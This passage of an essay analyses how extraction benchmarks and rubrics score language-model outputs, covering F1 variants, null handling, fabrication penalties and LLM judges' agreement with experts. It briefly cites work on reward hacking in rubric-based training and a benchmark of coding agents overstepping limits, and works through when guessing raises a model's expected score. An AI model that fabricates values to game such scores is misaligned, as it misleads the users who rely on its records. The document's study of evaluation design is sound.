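Chinchor and Sundheim print a sample report for a system with 49% precision and 57% recall. That system's break-even is 11% with β = 2, 26% with β = 1 and 41% with β = 0.5. Even β = 0.5, which favors correctness, therefore rewards some values that are more likely to be wrong than right. With β = 0.5, a perfect score has a break-even of 80%, so a break-even of 90% requires a smaller β.

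These thresholds assume the 1993 formulas, which count a wrong value against both precision and recall. If it counts against only one of them, no matter which, F1 becomes

2 × right ÷ (2 × right + wrong + fabricated + omitted)

A wrong value now lowers the score exactly as much as an omission. If the document certainly states a value, a guess can't lower the score, so the break-even is 0. Counting wrong values once also raises output C's F1 from 0.875 to 0.933, which puts it ahead of B in the contract ranking.

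### Error rates from the 1990s

Extraction researchers were already dissatisfied with F1 three decades ago. For the fifth Message Understanding Conference, in 1993, the organizers replaced it as the main measure with an error rate:

(wrong + fabricated + omitted) ÷ (right + wrong + fabricated + omitted)

Near matches counted as half an error. Chinchor and Sundheim give several reasons for the change. Precision and recall don't show how many errors are wrong values, because each wrong value lowers both. They also measure success, and the organizers thought focusing on success would do less to motivate teams whose scores were approaching 50%.

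Error rate and F1 can differ considerably in theory. In one example, three hypothetical systems all have an error rate of 73%, but their F1 scores are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. The system with the lowest F1 has 25 wrong values and the one with the highest has five. In the 1993 results, however, both measures ranked the systems in the same order. Error rate separated slightly more of them, with statistically significant differences between four additional pairs.

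Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, made a sharper complaint about F1. They rewrote 1 − F1 as an error rate:

(wrong + ½ fabricated + ½ omitted) ÷ (right + wrong + ½ fabricated + ½ omitted)

F1 therefore counts a fabrication or an omission as half an error, which makes systems look better than they are. No choice of β fixes this, because β only shifts weight between fabrications and omissions. The conference's error rate counts each as a full error, but fabrications also increase its denominator, which weakens their penalty. A system that misses every value has an error rate of 100% whether it returns nothing or invents some values.

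Their alternative, the slot error rate, divides by the number of values the document states:

(wrong + fabricated + omitted) ÷ stated

If the second system invents one value for every five in the document, its slot error rate is 120%. On the hardest task of the sixth conference, the best system had a 1 − F1 of 43.6% and a slot error rate of 61.2%.

Makhoul and colleagues justify equal weights on the grounds that each error in a record needs one correction. That reasoning suits the lawyer who checks everything. When nobody checks, a wrong value does two kinds of damage, because the record loses the true value and gains a false one. F1's heavier penalty for wrong values is then easier to defend. Chinchor and Sundheim likewise thought counting a wrong value twice was reasonable in many cases, though less so when the value was partly correct.

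The slot error rate doesn't discourage guessing either. A wrong value and an omission both count as one error, so filling a field improves the expected score when p > q, just as it does under plain accuracy. For a fixed schema with one value per field, the two measures contain the same information, because the fields counted as errors are exactly those that get no credit under accuracy.

### The three extractions under each rule

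The contract from the earlier example has eight stated values and two empty fields. Output A omits two values, B invents two, and C gets one date wrong.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, 1993 formulas | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.875 | B |
| F1, wrong values counted once | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.933 | C |
| Conference error rate (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 | C |
| Slot error rate (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | C |
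| Accuracy with credited nulls | 8/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 | C |
| Right values, minus 0.5 per bad value | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | B |
| Right values, minus 1 per bad value | 6 | 6 | 6 | tie |
| Right values, minus 2 per bad value | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |

In the last three rows, C scores halfway between A and B, so it can never win outright. B wins when the penalty is below 1, because its extra correct values add more to its score than its fabrications subtract. Above 1, A wins because it has fewer fabricated values. At exactly 1, all three tie, and the rubric needs another rule to choose between them.

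C can win if the rubric also scores empty fields. With a credit b for each correct null and a deduction d for each omission, C beats B when the penalty c is above 1 − 2b and beats A when c is below 1 + 2d. If b and d are both 0.25, C wins at any penalty between 0.5 and 1.5. A rubric writer who considers C the best of the three should therefore check how the rubric scores empty fields before changing the penalty.

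### Charging twice for one mistake

The third line of the specimen rubric deducts points for fabrications that have already lowered the correctness grade. B's two fabrications lower its average of correctness and coverage from 1.00 to 0.90, or 0.05 each. If the rubric then deducts another 0.05 for each one, B falls to 0.80 and the total penalty doubles. B loses its lead over A and C if the extra deduction exceeds 0.0125 per fabrication.

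Charging twice can be deliberate. Correctness counts wrong and fabricated values equally, and someone who considers fabrications worse needs an extra deduction to express that. But the sum of the charges is what determines the incentive. If every value that isn't right loses 1 point and a fabricated one loses another, the penalty is 1 for a wrong value and 2 for a fabrication. With no points for empty fields, filling pays when

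p > (1 + q) ÷ 2

If there is a 20% chance that the document states no value, the break-even is 60% instead of 50%. If that chance is a third or more, filling the field never raises the expected score, because p can't be higher than 1 − q. The model should then leave the field empty even if it is sure that its candidate is correct whenever the document states a value. That may be sensible for a liability cap, but a rubric writer who overlooked the first penalty wouldn't have intended it.

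### Subtracting points or crediting faults avoided

A rubric can also handle fabrication with a negatively weighted criterion, such as −2 for "gives a liability cap although the contract has none". Two common scoring methods are to subtract the penalties from the points earned and divide by the total of the positive weights, or to give credit for each fault avoided. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method. It adds the weights of the positive criteria an answer meets to the absolute values of the negative weights the answer avoids, then divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

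Suppose the contract rubric gives 1 point for each of the eight stated values and −2 for inventing a value in either of the other two fields. The positive weights total 8, and the absolute values of all the weights total 12. The table adds an empty record and a poor one that has two correct values and two fabricated ones.

| Output | Points | Subtracting, ÷ 8 | Crediting faults avoided, ÷ 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
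| A | 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| B | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C | 7 | 0.875 | 0.92 |
| Empty record | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Poor record | −2 | −0.25 | 0.17 |

For a single document, the two methods always give the same ranking, because the last column is (points + 4) ÷ 12. The differences appear when someone averages scores across many documents. Crediting avoided faults gives an empty record a third of the maximum here, and more for a document with more absent fields. Chinchor and Sundheim excluded correct nulls because of this problem. The gap between A and B also shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17.

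With both methods, the penalty for a fabrication varies by document. When the scorer divides by the positive total, a 2-point deduction lowers the score by 0.25 on the contract but by only about 0.005 on a filing with 369 stated values. In an average across documents, one fabrication in the contract therefore counts as much as 46 in the filing. Adding up the points for all documents before dividing would remove the difference, but long documents would then dominate the result.

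Subtracting penalties can also produce negative scores. If the scorer raises these to zero, as *Autorubric* does, a record whose penalties exceed its credit scores the same as an empty one, and further fabrications don't lower its score.

The floor also lowers the break-even confidence for records just above it. If the other fields have earned s points, and s is less than c, a bad value can lower the score by only s points, so the break-even confidence is s/(1 + s). With a penalty of 9 and 3 points from the other fields, it is 75% instead of 90%. With 0 points, any guess is worth making. A scorer can avoid this by keeping negative scores for individual documents and applying the floor only to the final average.

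## Scoring rules in current extraction benchmarks and pipelines

Four scoring schemes from 2026 show how evaluators settle these questions in practice. Two are unrelated benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench*. Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI released one in February, and Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, released the other in July. In October, Vieira-Vieira and colleagues described the third scheme, which was used to evaluate the Bayer and Roche systems. The fourth, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), tests how well models fill in 30 standard fields about a machine-learning dataset, such as its license and known biases, from the paper that introduced it.

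The schemes show what evaluators do, but none of the four papers tests whether its rules pick the records that users would prefer.

### Who decides whether a value is right

Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex score extraction entirely with a program. It converts dates to a common format, collapses repeated spaces and then, for almost all fields, requires an exact match, including upper and lower case. The number 1000 doesn't match the text "1,000", and "ABC Corp" doesn't match "ABC Corporation" unless the reference answer lists both. References can list several accepted readings and, for scanned forms, relax particular rules, for example by ignoring case or a final period. Zhang and colleagues fix these exceptions before scoring and apply them to every system. The same output therefore always gets the same score, but whoever prepares the references has to foresee every acceptable answer.

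At Contextual AI, schema writers specify a scoring method for each field in the schema. In a credit agreement, the ID must match exactly, while the loan amount can be off by a small margin such as 0.1%. The borrower's name goes to a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and passes if it scores at least 0.7. Schema writers can add instructions for the judge, such as to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as the same.

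This flexibility also lets the author choose an unsuitable method. One available option, fuzzy matching with an 80% threshold, would pass output C's wrong effective date.

*CroissantMiner* divides the scoring by type of field. A program scores ten mostly short fields, such as the license and the publication date, and a judge, GLM-5, scores the other 20, including the method of data collection. At Bayer and Roche, a judge scores every field.

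None of these judges reads the source document, so the scores depend on the reference answers. Annotators at Contextual AI spent 67.9 hours writing references by hand for 35 documents, including eight hours on each financial filing. The other two benchmarks use model output for some of their reference answers. For real business documents, Zhang and colleagues run several extraction systems and accept the values that all the systems agree on. Coding agents examine the disagreements, and a person settles any that remain uncertain.

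Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft every value, and at least three people rated each draft. To measure how much this procedure helps the model that wrote the drafts, they repeated it for ten papers with drafts from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634, while other systems' scores moved by only 0.026 on average. They therefore left Sonnet 4.5 out of their main ranking.

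### Empty fields and invented values

The schemes differ most in how they treat a correct null:

| Scheme | Correct null | Fabricated value | Omission | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual AI | not stated | field fails | field fails | field fails |
| LlamaIndex | counts as right | lowers precision and recall | lowers precision and recall | lowers precision and recall |
| Bayer and Roche | no effect | lowers precision | lowers recall | lowers precision |
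| CroissantMiner | left out of the average | scores 0 | scores 0 | scores 0 |

LlamaIndex's program treats a field that is absent from the output as null, so each single-valued field in the schema has one expected entry and one returned entry, even if both are null. A match counts as correct in both precision and recall, and anything else counts as an error in both, so the two ratios are equal. Output A had a correctness of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.75 under the 1993 formulas. Under LlamaIndex's rule, it gets 0.80 for both because eight of the ten fields match.

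Precision and recall can differ only on lists of records. Suppose a contract has a schedule of ten payments, each with a due date, an amount and a payment method. If a model returns only the first eight payments, all correctly, then all 24 returned values are correct, but the document contains 30. Precision for the schedule is 100% and recall is 80%. If the model instead returns all ten correctly and adds two invented ones, recall is 100% and precision is 30 out of 36, or 83%.

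A gap between precision and recall is a useful sign that a system stopped early or added records. On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average precision of 83.7% and an average recall of 26.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the values it returned were often correct but that many records were missing. For single-valued fields, however, the score penalizes missing and invented values equally. It therefore can't distinguish a cautious system from one that invents values, and it rewards guessing just as plain accuracy does.

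Crediting correct nulls also rewards empty output, which Chinchor and Sundheim wanted to avoid in 1993. An empty JSON object would score 0.20 on the contract, because two of its ten fields should be empty. The score could be much higher on LlamaIndex's tax returns, whose schemas have more than 1,300 fields, including optional schedules the taxpayer may not have filed.

Arda and colleagues skip correct nulls for this reason, as 27.7% of the fields in their human-checked references are empty. Skipping them makes the denominator depend on the output. Output A's two correct nulls drop out of the average, leaving six right values out of eight. Output B gets eight out of ten because its two fabrications count as zeros. This rule encourages guessing slightly more than LlamaIndex's does. A guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds the product of the chance that the document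 states nothing and the average score on the other fields.

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between fields that have a value, fields that are explicitly null, and fields that are absent from the output. Developers can then see whether the model returned null or skipped the field.

The paper's main result, the pass rate, doesn't use this distinction. It is the share of all schema fields that pass, so a correct null must either pass or fail, but the paper doesn't state which. If it passes, C gets 9 out of 10, and A and B get 8. If it fails, B wins with 8, ahead of C with 7 and A with 6, because the last two fields could earn credit only if they were filled. Correct nulls are presumably meant to pass.

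The Bayer and Roche evaluation uses six verdicts. When the experts have entered a value, the verdict is correct, partially correct, incorrect or not extracted. When they haven't, returning nothing is correct and returning any value is a false positive. For example, "fasted" is a false positive for a study whose reference gives the animals' fasting status as "Not Available".

Wrong values lower only precision in this scheme, which makes recall hard to interpret. Roche's system had a recall of 100% and a precision of 73% for the anesthetic used before blood collection. One recurring error was confusing anesthetics with euthanasia drugs. Under the 1993 formulas, recall could be from 73% to 100%, depending on how many false positives replaced a correct value.

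In this evaluation, an unsupported value doesn't always count as a fabrication. For the "strain" field, Bayer instructs the model to assume a default if the report doesn't name a strain, such as beagle for dogs or Göttingen for pigs. The default counts as correct if it matches the experts' reference, even though the report doesn't support it. The reference may well contain a strain that the report never mentions, because the experts sometimes consulted other company records.

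### Partial matches and extra detail

Partial matches earn full credit in the Bayer and Roche evaluation. If a report says that animals received a drug by "oral gavage", meaning through a tube into the stomach, the judge should rate "oral" as partially correct. The formula then counts it as a true positive, the same as an exact answer. Bayer's prompt for the judge gives other examples of partial matches, such as an address with the right country but no city, and a range of 19–24 when the reference is 22–25. The exception is dates, which are incorrect if the day is wrong, even when the month and year are right.

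This rule scores "correct" and "partially correct" answers the same. The score is therefore less sensitive to the judge's borderline verdicts, but a precision of 98% can include many vague answers. For example, someone choosing historical control animals by how they received a drug might need to know whether "oral" meant a tube or medicated food.

*CroissantMiner* gives half credit. Its judge uses a three-point scale:

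- 1, or correct, if the answer contains the essential facts of the reference. This scores 1.
- 2, or partially correct, if the answer covers the topic but misses the central claim, distorts a key fact or adds clearly unrelated material. This scores 0.5.
- 3, or not correct, if the answer contradicts the reference or is about something else. This scores 0.

The rubric explicitly accepts different wording, a different order, minor omissions and accurate extra detail. For example, the reference answer for one field, on who annotated a dataset, is "Graduate and undergraduate students". Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that crowdworkers had provided a baseline for human accuracy, and its answer still earned credit. By contrast, the strict version of Tan and colleagues' score treats too much detail as an error.

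Accepting only accurate detail is sensible, but this judge can't enforce the condition because it receives the field name, the reference and the extracted value, but not the paper. If a model adds an invented fact to a correct one, the judge has nothing to check the addition against. A fabrication is therefore more likely to go undetected inside a long answer than in a field of its own, where the rubric requires the lowest grade for any content if the reference is empty.

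Arda and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings. Two of them rated 200 extracted values, with difficult cases deliberately overrepresented, and a third author settled their disagreements. The judge's grade matched the final human grade in 71.5% of cases, about as often as the first two raters matched each other (72.0%). In 45 of the 57 cases where the judge's grade differed from the final human grade, the judge was more lenient, so scores on these fields are probably somewhat too high, though not equally for every system. The judge was too lenient on 13.8% of the audited values from Claude-based systems and on 26.1% of the others.

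In an earlier check on 60 values, used to choose among six candidate judges, GLM-5's agreement with people was 0.890, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on the same values fell to 0.708 after the team revised the rubric and corrected the references. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the rubric's new wording, because the references changed too. Neither Ferguson and colleagues nor Vieira-Vieira and colleagues report comparing their judges with people.

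The two *ExtractBench* benchmarks mostly avoid partial credit for individual values. In Contextual AI's benchmark, a judged value passes if it scores at least 0.70 and fails otherwise. In LlamaIndex's, a value with extra or missing detail fails unless the references list it as an acceptable reading. LlamaIndex uses a similarity measure for only two free-text fields, which it took from another benchmark along with that benchmark's scoring code.

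### Matching up the items of a list

Before scoring a list, the scorer has to decide which returned item corresponds to which item in the reference. Suppose a contract schedules two payments, and a model returns them in reverse order with two mistakes:

| | Due date | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, payment 1 | June 1 | $10,000 | transfer |
| Contract, payment 2 | July 1 | $10,000 | check |
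| Output, payment 1 | July 1 | $10,000 | transfer |
| Output, payment 2 | June 1 | $1,000 | transfer |

If the scorer compares the lists by position, the first pair agrees on the amount and the method and the second pair agrees on nothing, so the output gets two of six values right. If the scorer instead matches the two July payments and the two June payments, each pair has one mistake, and the output gets four of six right.

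LlamaIndex's program uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of records with the fewest mismatched values. The order of the records therefore doesn't affect the score, and extra copies of a record are left unpaired, which lowers precision. But simple lists inside a record, such as the names of two people who must approve a payment, have to match exactly, including their order.

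This pairing always favors the output. If the two lists have the same length, every returned record gets a partner, even an invented one. Suppose a model omits a $10,000 transfer due on August 1 and invents a $10,000 transfer due on September 1. The program pairs the two and counts two of the three values as correct. It therefore scores an omitted record and a fabricated one as a single wrong date, and precision and recall stay equal.

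A judge can avoid this mistake. At Contextual AI, the judge receives both lists, the schema and the scoring criteria for each field. It returns the matched pairs, the reference items the model missed and the returned items that match nothing. The scoring methods in the schema then apply to each matched pair. The judge could report the August payment as missed and the September payment as spurious. But it could also pair records wrongly, and the paper reports no test of how often it does. The judge also has to process long lists in batches.

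LlamaIndex counts every value in every record of a list, while Contextual AI's pass rate counts each schema field once per document, however many values the field contains. Contextual AI's benchmark therefore has 12,867 reference values but only 3,086 scored fields per model. Its six research papers contain 1,998 reference values, largely because of their long citation lists, but contribute only 96 fields. For tables of sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to structural differences in nested athlete records, whose individual values were often largely correct. LlamaIndex's method would give credit for the correct values.

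The Bayer and Roche evaluation has few lists. Bayer's judge receives all of a field's values together, often separated by semicolons, and ignores their order. Roche scores each test facility separately, so its 202 reports produced 220 facility names.

### Records that fail as a whole

In both *ExtractBench* benchmarks, every field in a document scores zero if the system returns no usable JSON. This rule largely determined the results in Contextual AI's benchmark. Six models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each processed 35 documents. Only 107 of the 210 outputs were valid, and the overall pass rate was 4.6%. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, although these outputs tended to come from the easier documents.

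All 42 attempts at financial filings with the 369-field schema failed the gate. In 20 of them, the problem was a trailing comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON parsers reject. If a program had removed these commas before scoring, the extracted values might have earned some credit. The two Claude models also scored zero on every credit agreement, because Anthropic's interface didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages.

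The financial filings had an outsized effect on the pass rate because it pools all fields, and they make up 84% of the fields despite being only seven of the 35 documents. Without them, the pass rate would be 28.0%. LlamaIndex instead scores each document and averages the scores, so a one-page form counts as much as a 114-page list of creditors with 86,242 values. Pooling is valid for estimating the share of fields that will be right, and averaging by document is valid for estimating how well a typical document will turn out.

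The best systems can now handle large schemas. In LlamaIndex's tests in June and July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, returned usable output for all 370 documents, including tax returns with more than 1,300 fields, and averaged 93.6%. Unusable output still lowered other systems' scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing usable for 43 documents, nearly always because the schema or document exceeded a size limit, and each of these counted as zero in its average of 79.8%.

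LlamaIndex's own product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, came first on ExtractBench with 95.6%. LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* announced the benchmark and this version of the product together. Similarly, two settings of DocuPipe's own product take the first two places on its 50-document benchmark, *DocuBench*, ahead of Gemini. Both companies have published their data and scoring code, so others can check the calculations. Zhang and colleagues state that they didn't tune any system to the benchmark. But a company that chooses the documents, schemas and scoring rules can favor its own product without intending to, because it builds the benchmark and the product around the same idea of what matters. A two-point lead here is weak evidence that the product is better.

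### One contract under the four schemes

The three extractions of the constructed contract show how much these choices matter. In the original example, B and C both had the right payment term, and A left it empty. Suppose instead that the contract requires payment "within 30 days of receiving the invoice", and that B and C return only "30 days", which a judge rates as partially correct. The last two columns give the scores for B and C with this change, which doesn't affect A's score.

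| Scheme | A | B | C | B, partial match | C, partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Roche (F1) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| CroissantMiner | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Contextual AI, if correct nulls pass | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Contextual AI, if correct nulls fail | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

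The Contextual AI rows assume that "30 days" scores below the judge's threshold of 0.7. If it scores higher, B and C keep their original scores.

C usually ranks first, but its lead over A depends on how much credit the partial match "30 days" receives. C is well ahead with full credit, less so with half credit, and tied with A with none. The order of A and B also depends on this credit. B ranks ahead of A in the Bayer and Roche scheme, ties with it under *CroissantMiner*'s rule, and ranks behind it under LlamaIndex's. B ranks first overall only if correct nulls are scored as failures.

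A never wins outright, although it is the only output without a wrong or fabricated value. None of the schemes penalizes a bad value more than an omission, so A gets no advantage from omitting values instead of giving bad ones. That may suit a benchmark meant for many kinds of users, but it would not suit the payment system, which acts on records without human review and for which A was the safer choice.

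None of the four schemes ranks its criteria by priority, and none lets a fabricated value override the scores for the rest of the record. The closest is *CroissantMiner*'s instruction to give the lowest grade to any content in a field that should be empty, but this affects only that field. A record with 29 correct values and one fabrication would still score 29 out of 30. Four schemes are too few to show that such rules are rare, particularly as companies may not publish the rubrics they use internally.

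## How well judges' verdicts on extractions match experts'

A fabrication penalty applies to the values a judge flags, which may not be the ones the model invented. When the judge flags a value that the document supports, the penalty discourages the model from returning correct answers. How large the penalty should be therefore depends on how often the judge's verdicts match the verdicts of people who checked the same values.

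### Comparisons on extraction tasks

The weakest results come from *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Laskar, Jahan and colleagues, 2025). The extraction task was to find relations in biomedical texts, such as which drug causes which side effect. Eight inexpensive judges, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and open models with under 10 billion parameters, received the text, the reference relations and a model's answer. They had to count the relations in the answer and how many were correct. Across three datasets with 1,850 texts, GPT-4o-mini matched human annotators on both counts for 48% to 59% of answers. No other judge reached 50% on any dataset.

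This measure is strict, since misjudging one relation out of ten makes the whole answer a miss. The format of the answers also mattered. The original answers were free text, so Laskar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo redo the task in both free text and JSON. With JSON, the eight judges' average rose from 39% to 62% on relations between chemicals and diseases, but by only about four points on each of the other two datasets. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the two sets of answers separately, so the JSON answers may also have had simpler content. Structured extraction normally produces JSON, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

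Most later studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. If two raters each pass 90% of values at random, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, kappa is 0.5.

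Pan, Dadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction*, used GPT-5 both to extract configuration steps from 50 manuals for Huawei network switches and to judge the results. The judge saw the source text but no reference answer, and gave seven yes-or-no verdicts per manual on each of three tasks. Two of the paper's authors judged the same items by hand. Kappa between the judge and the two authors was 0.80 for extracting the outline of steps, 0.76 for matching the outline to the detailed procedure and 0.72 for extracting the procedure. Kappa between the two authors was 0.90 to 0.96.

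These results aren't directly comparable with the biomedical ones because the measures differ. But Laskar and colleagues' figures are now a poor guide to what a judge can do, because they tested budget models, mostly from 2024. Pan and colleagues' results are also typical of recent work in healthcare, a neighboring field, where ten studies collected in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) have kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

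Most of GPT-5's disagreements with people came from strictness. It rejected commands that included an extra word such as "run", and text with missing spaces or line breaks. It also wrongly reported missing asterisks and spelling mistakes. GPT-5 missed a real extraction error in only two of the disagreements.

A judge can also be too generous. *Comparison of Unsupervised Metrics for Evaluating Judicial Decision Extraction* compared GPT-4.1-mini's scores for passages from Russian court decisions, given from 1 to 5, with 7,168 expert reviews. The correlation was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average for each type of passage stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.62, for the court's evaluation of the evidence, to 0.95, for the ruling. The judge's scores therefore barely reflected which passages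 were hard to extract. Comparing word frequencies in the extraction and the decision gave a correlation of 0.54, although this was for whole decisions, where averaging removes some of the noise.

Disagreement can occur mostly in a few fields. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on 521 fields of citation records with a person's. They agreed on 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa was 0.84 without the publication type and digital identifier fields. The person had accepted related publication types as partial matches and the judge had not. A more explicit rule for that field might fix this.

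### When fabrications are rare

Overall agreement reveals little about how well a judge detects something rare. Suppose a model returns 10,000 values, of which 2% are fabricated, and the judge catches 90% of the fabrications but wrongly flags 5% of the sound values:

| | Fabricated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

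The judge is right about 94.9% of the values, but only 180 of the 670 values it flags as fabricated (27%) actually are. Sound values are so much more common than fabrications that the 5% of sound values it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of fabrications it catches.

A much worse judge can have almost the same overall agreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that judges accepted over 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. The table compares a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% to the one above, and to one that never flags anything:

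| Judge | Share fabricated | Agreement | Kappa | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 2% | 98.0% | 0 | none |
| Catches 25%, wrongly flags 4% | 2% | 94.6% | 0.13 | 11% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 | 27% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 82% |

The first three judges differ in kappa but not in agreement. But the last two rows describe the same judge, whose kappa doubles when fabrications are more common. A kappa of 0.8 measured on a test set full of errors therefore doesn't apply to an extraction system that makes few.

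Kappa can also fall to zero or below when nearly every case gets the same verdict, because a few disagreements then largely determine the score. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts had a kappa of 0.85 with people's on one kind of violation and about zero on two rare kinds.

A judge with a respectable kappa can still raise many false flags. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) compared a judge's labels with a person's on whether each of 300 generated medical texts gave a patient a particular diagnosis. They agreed on 85% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.72, the same as the lowest of Pan and colleagues' three results. The judge missed no diagnoses, but 19 of the 51 it reported (37%) weren't there. In 15 of those 19, its only evidence was a mention of symptoms.

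*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good outputs they pass and the share of bad ones they catch. It is 92.5% for the judge in both of the last two rows. Balanced accuracy is better for comparing judges because it doesn't change with the number of fabrications. For the same reason, it can't predict what share of the flags will be right in a particular pipeline, which requires an estimate of how common fabrications are there.

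A random sample measures the share of fabrications a judge catches poorly. If 2% of values are fabricated, 200 randomly chosen values would contain about four fabrications, so a single miss would change the estimate by 25 percentage points. It is more efficient to have people check many of the values the judge flagged and a larger sample of those it passed, then weight the results by the size of each group.

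### What false flags cost a careful extractor

Suppose a scoring program gives 1 point for each value the judge passes and deducts 3 points for each value it flags. A model that returns 100 sound values should score 100. The judge in the example wrongly flags five of them, so the model gets 95 − 15 = 80, losing 20 points without making a mistake. A second model that returns 98 sound values and two fabrications should score 92 and gets about 73. The first model still leads on average, but by 6.8 points instead of 8.

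False flags also change which fields are worth filling. With a penalty of c, a sound value now earns 0.95 − 0.05c on average. At a penalty of 9, it earns 0.50 instead of 1, while a fabricated value loses 8. The break-even confidence rises from 90% to 94%, so a model that is 92% sure of a value should leave the field empty, although the rubric's author wanted it filled. At a penalty of 19, the model gains nothing on average by filling a field, even when it is certain of the value.

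Gates that reject a whole record on a single flag are even more sensitive to the judge's errors. If those errors are independent, a record with eight sound values has a 34% chance of rejection. A judge that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound values would reject 31% of error-free filings with 369 values each.

In practice, errors are unevenly spread. A judge that always rejects related publication types will penalize a model every time it returns one, and averaging over more documents won't remove that bias. But if the judge's error rates are known, the overall fabrication rate can be corrected easily. In the example, the judge flags 6.7% of values. Subtracting the 5% it would flag even with no fabrication, then dividing by 0.85, the difference between the rates at which it flags fabricated and genuine values, gives the true rate of 2%. This correction works for a report on a whole system,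 but it doesn't show which of the 670 flagged values deserve a penalty.

### Panels that flag only when unanimous

One way to reduce false flags is to ask the judge several times. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, did this with 21 judges that check responses to teachers and students. Each judge looks for one kind of fault, such as a false factual claim, excessive praise or text that breaks off. None of them grades extractions, but the faults they look for are also rare. Over six months, the judges gave 2.5 million verdicts, of which 140,000 were flags, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of the flags.

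For 16 of the 21 judges, the team now runs the same model with the same rubric up to three, four or five times, and a response fails only if every run fails it. The runs stop as soon as one passes the response, so most responses need only one call. The team also chose a model for each judge and softened most of the rubrics. Some rubrics now require a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the response, and others no longer fail a response over a single checklist item.

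On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision per flag therefore increased from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new judges also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe faults.

The additional correct flags must have come from the new models and rubrics or from differences in the checking, because the unanimity rule, which reruns the same judge, can only remove flags. Rohlfs and colleagues applied fixed rules as well as human review to the earlier flags, but checked all the later ones by hand. They tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new material. They didn't test the three changes separately.

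Of these changes, requiring a fault to dominate the response would be a mistake for extraction, since one invented liability cap matters even if the other nine fields are right. MagicSchool's judge for ungrounded claims, the closest to a fabrication check, went from flagging 4.15% of the test cases to none. It still caught every severe example, but nobody tested how many moderate ones it would miss.

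If three runs of the example judge made independent errors, counting only unanimous flags would catch 73% of fabrications and wrongly flag about one sound value in 8,000, so 99% of the flags would be right. But runs of the same model repeat the same mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags the same 3% of sound values every time, a panel of any number of runs will still flag them, and at most 38% of its flags can be right.

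Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines four systems that looked for debt covenants in companies' annual reports. When all four found no threshold in a report, a standard statistical model that estimates the truth from their answers put the probability that the report stated one below 0.0001. The paper shows that nobody can tell a shared error from a correct consensus using the answers alone, so somebody has to read some of the reports.

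Unanimity is also the wrong rule when judges are too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* instead proposes a veto that lets a minority of judges reject an output. The better rule for a fabrication penalty depends on whether the judges mainly invent faults or miss them.

### Checking against the document or a reference answer

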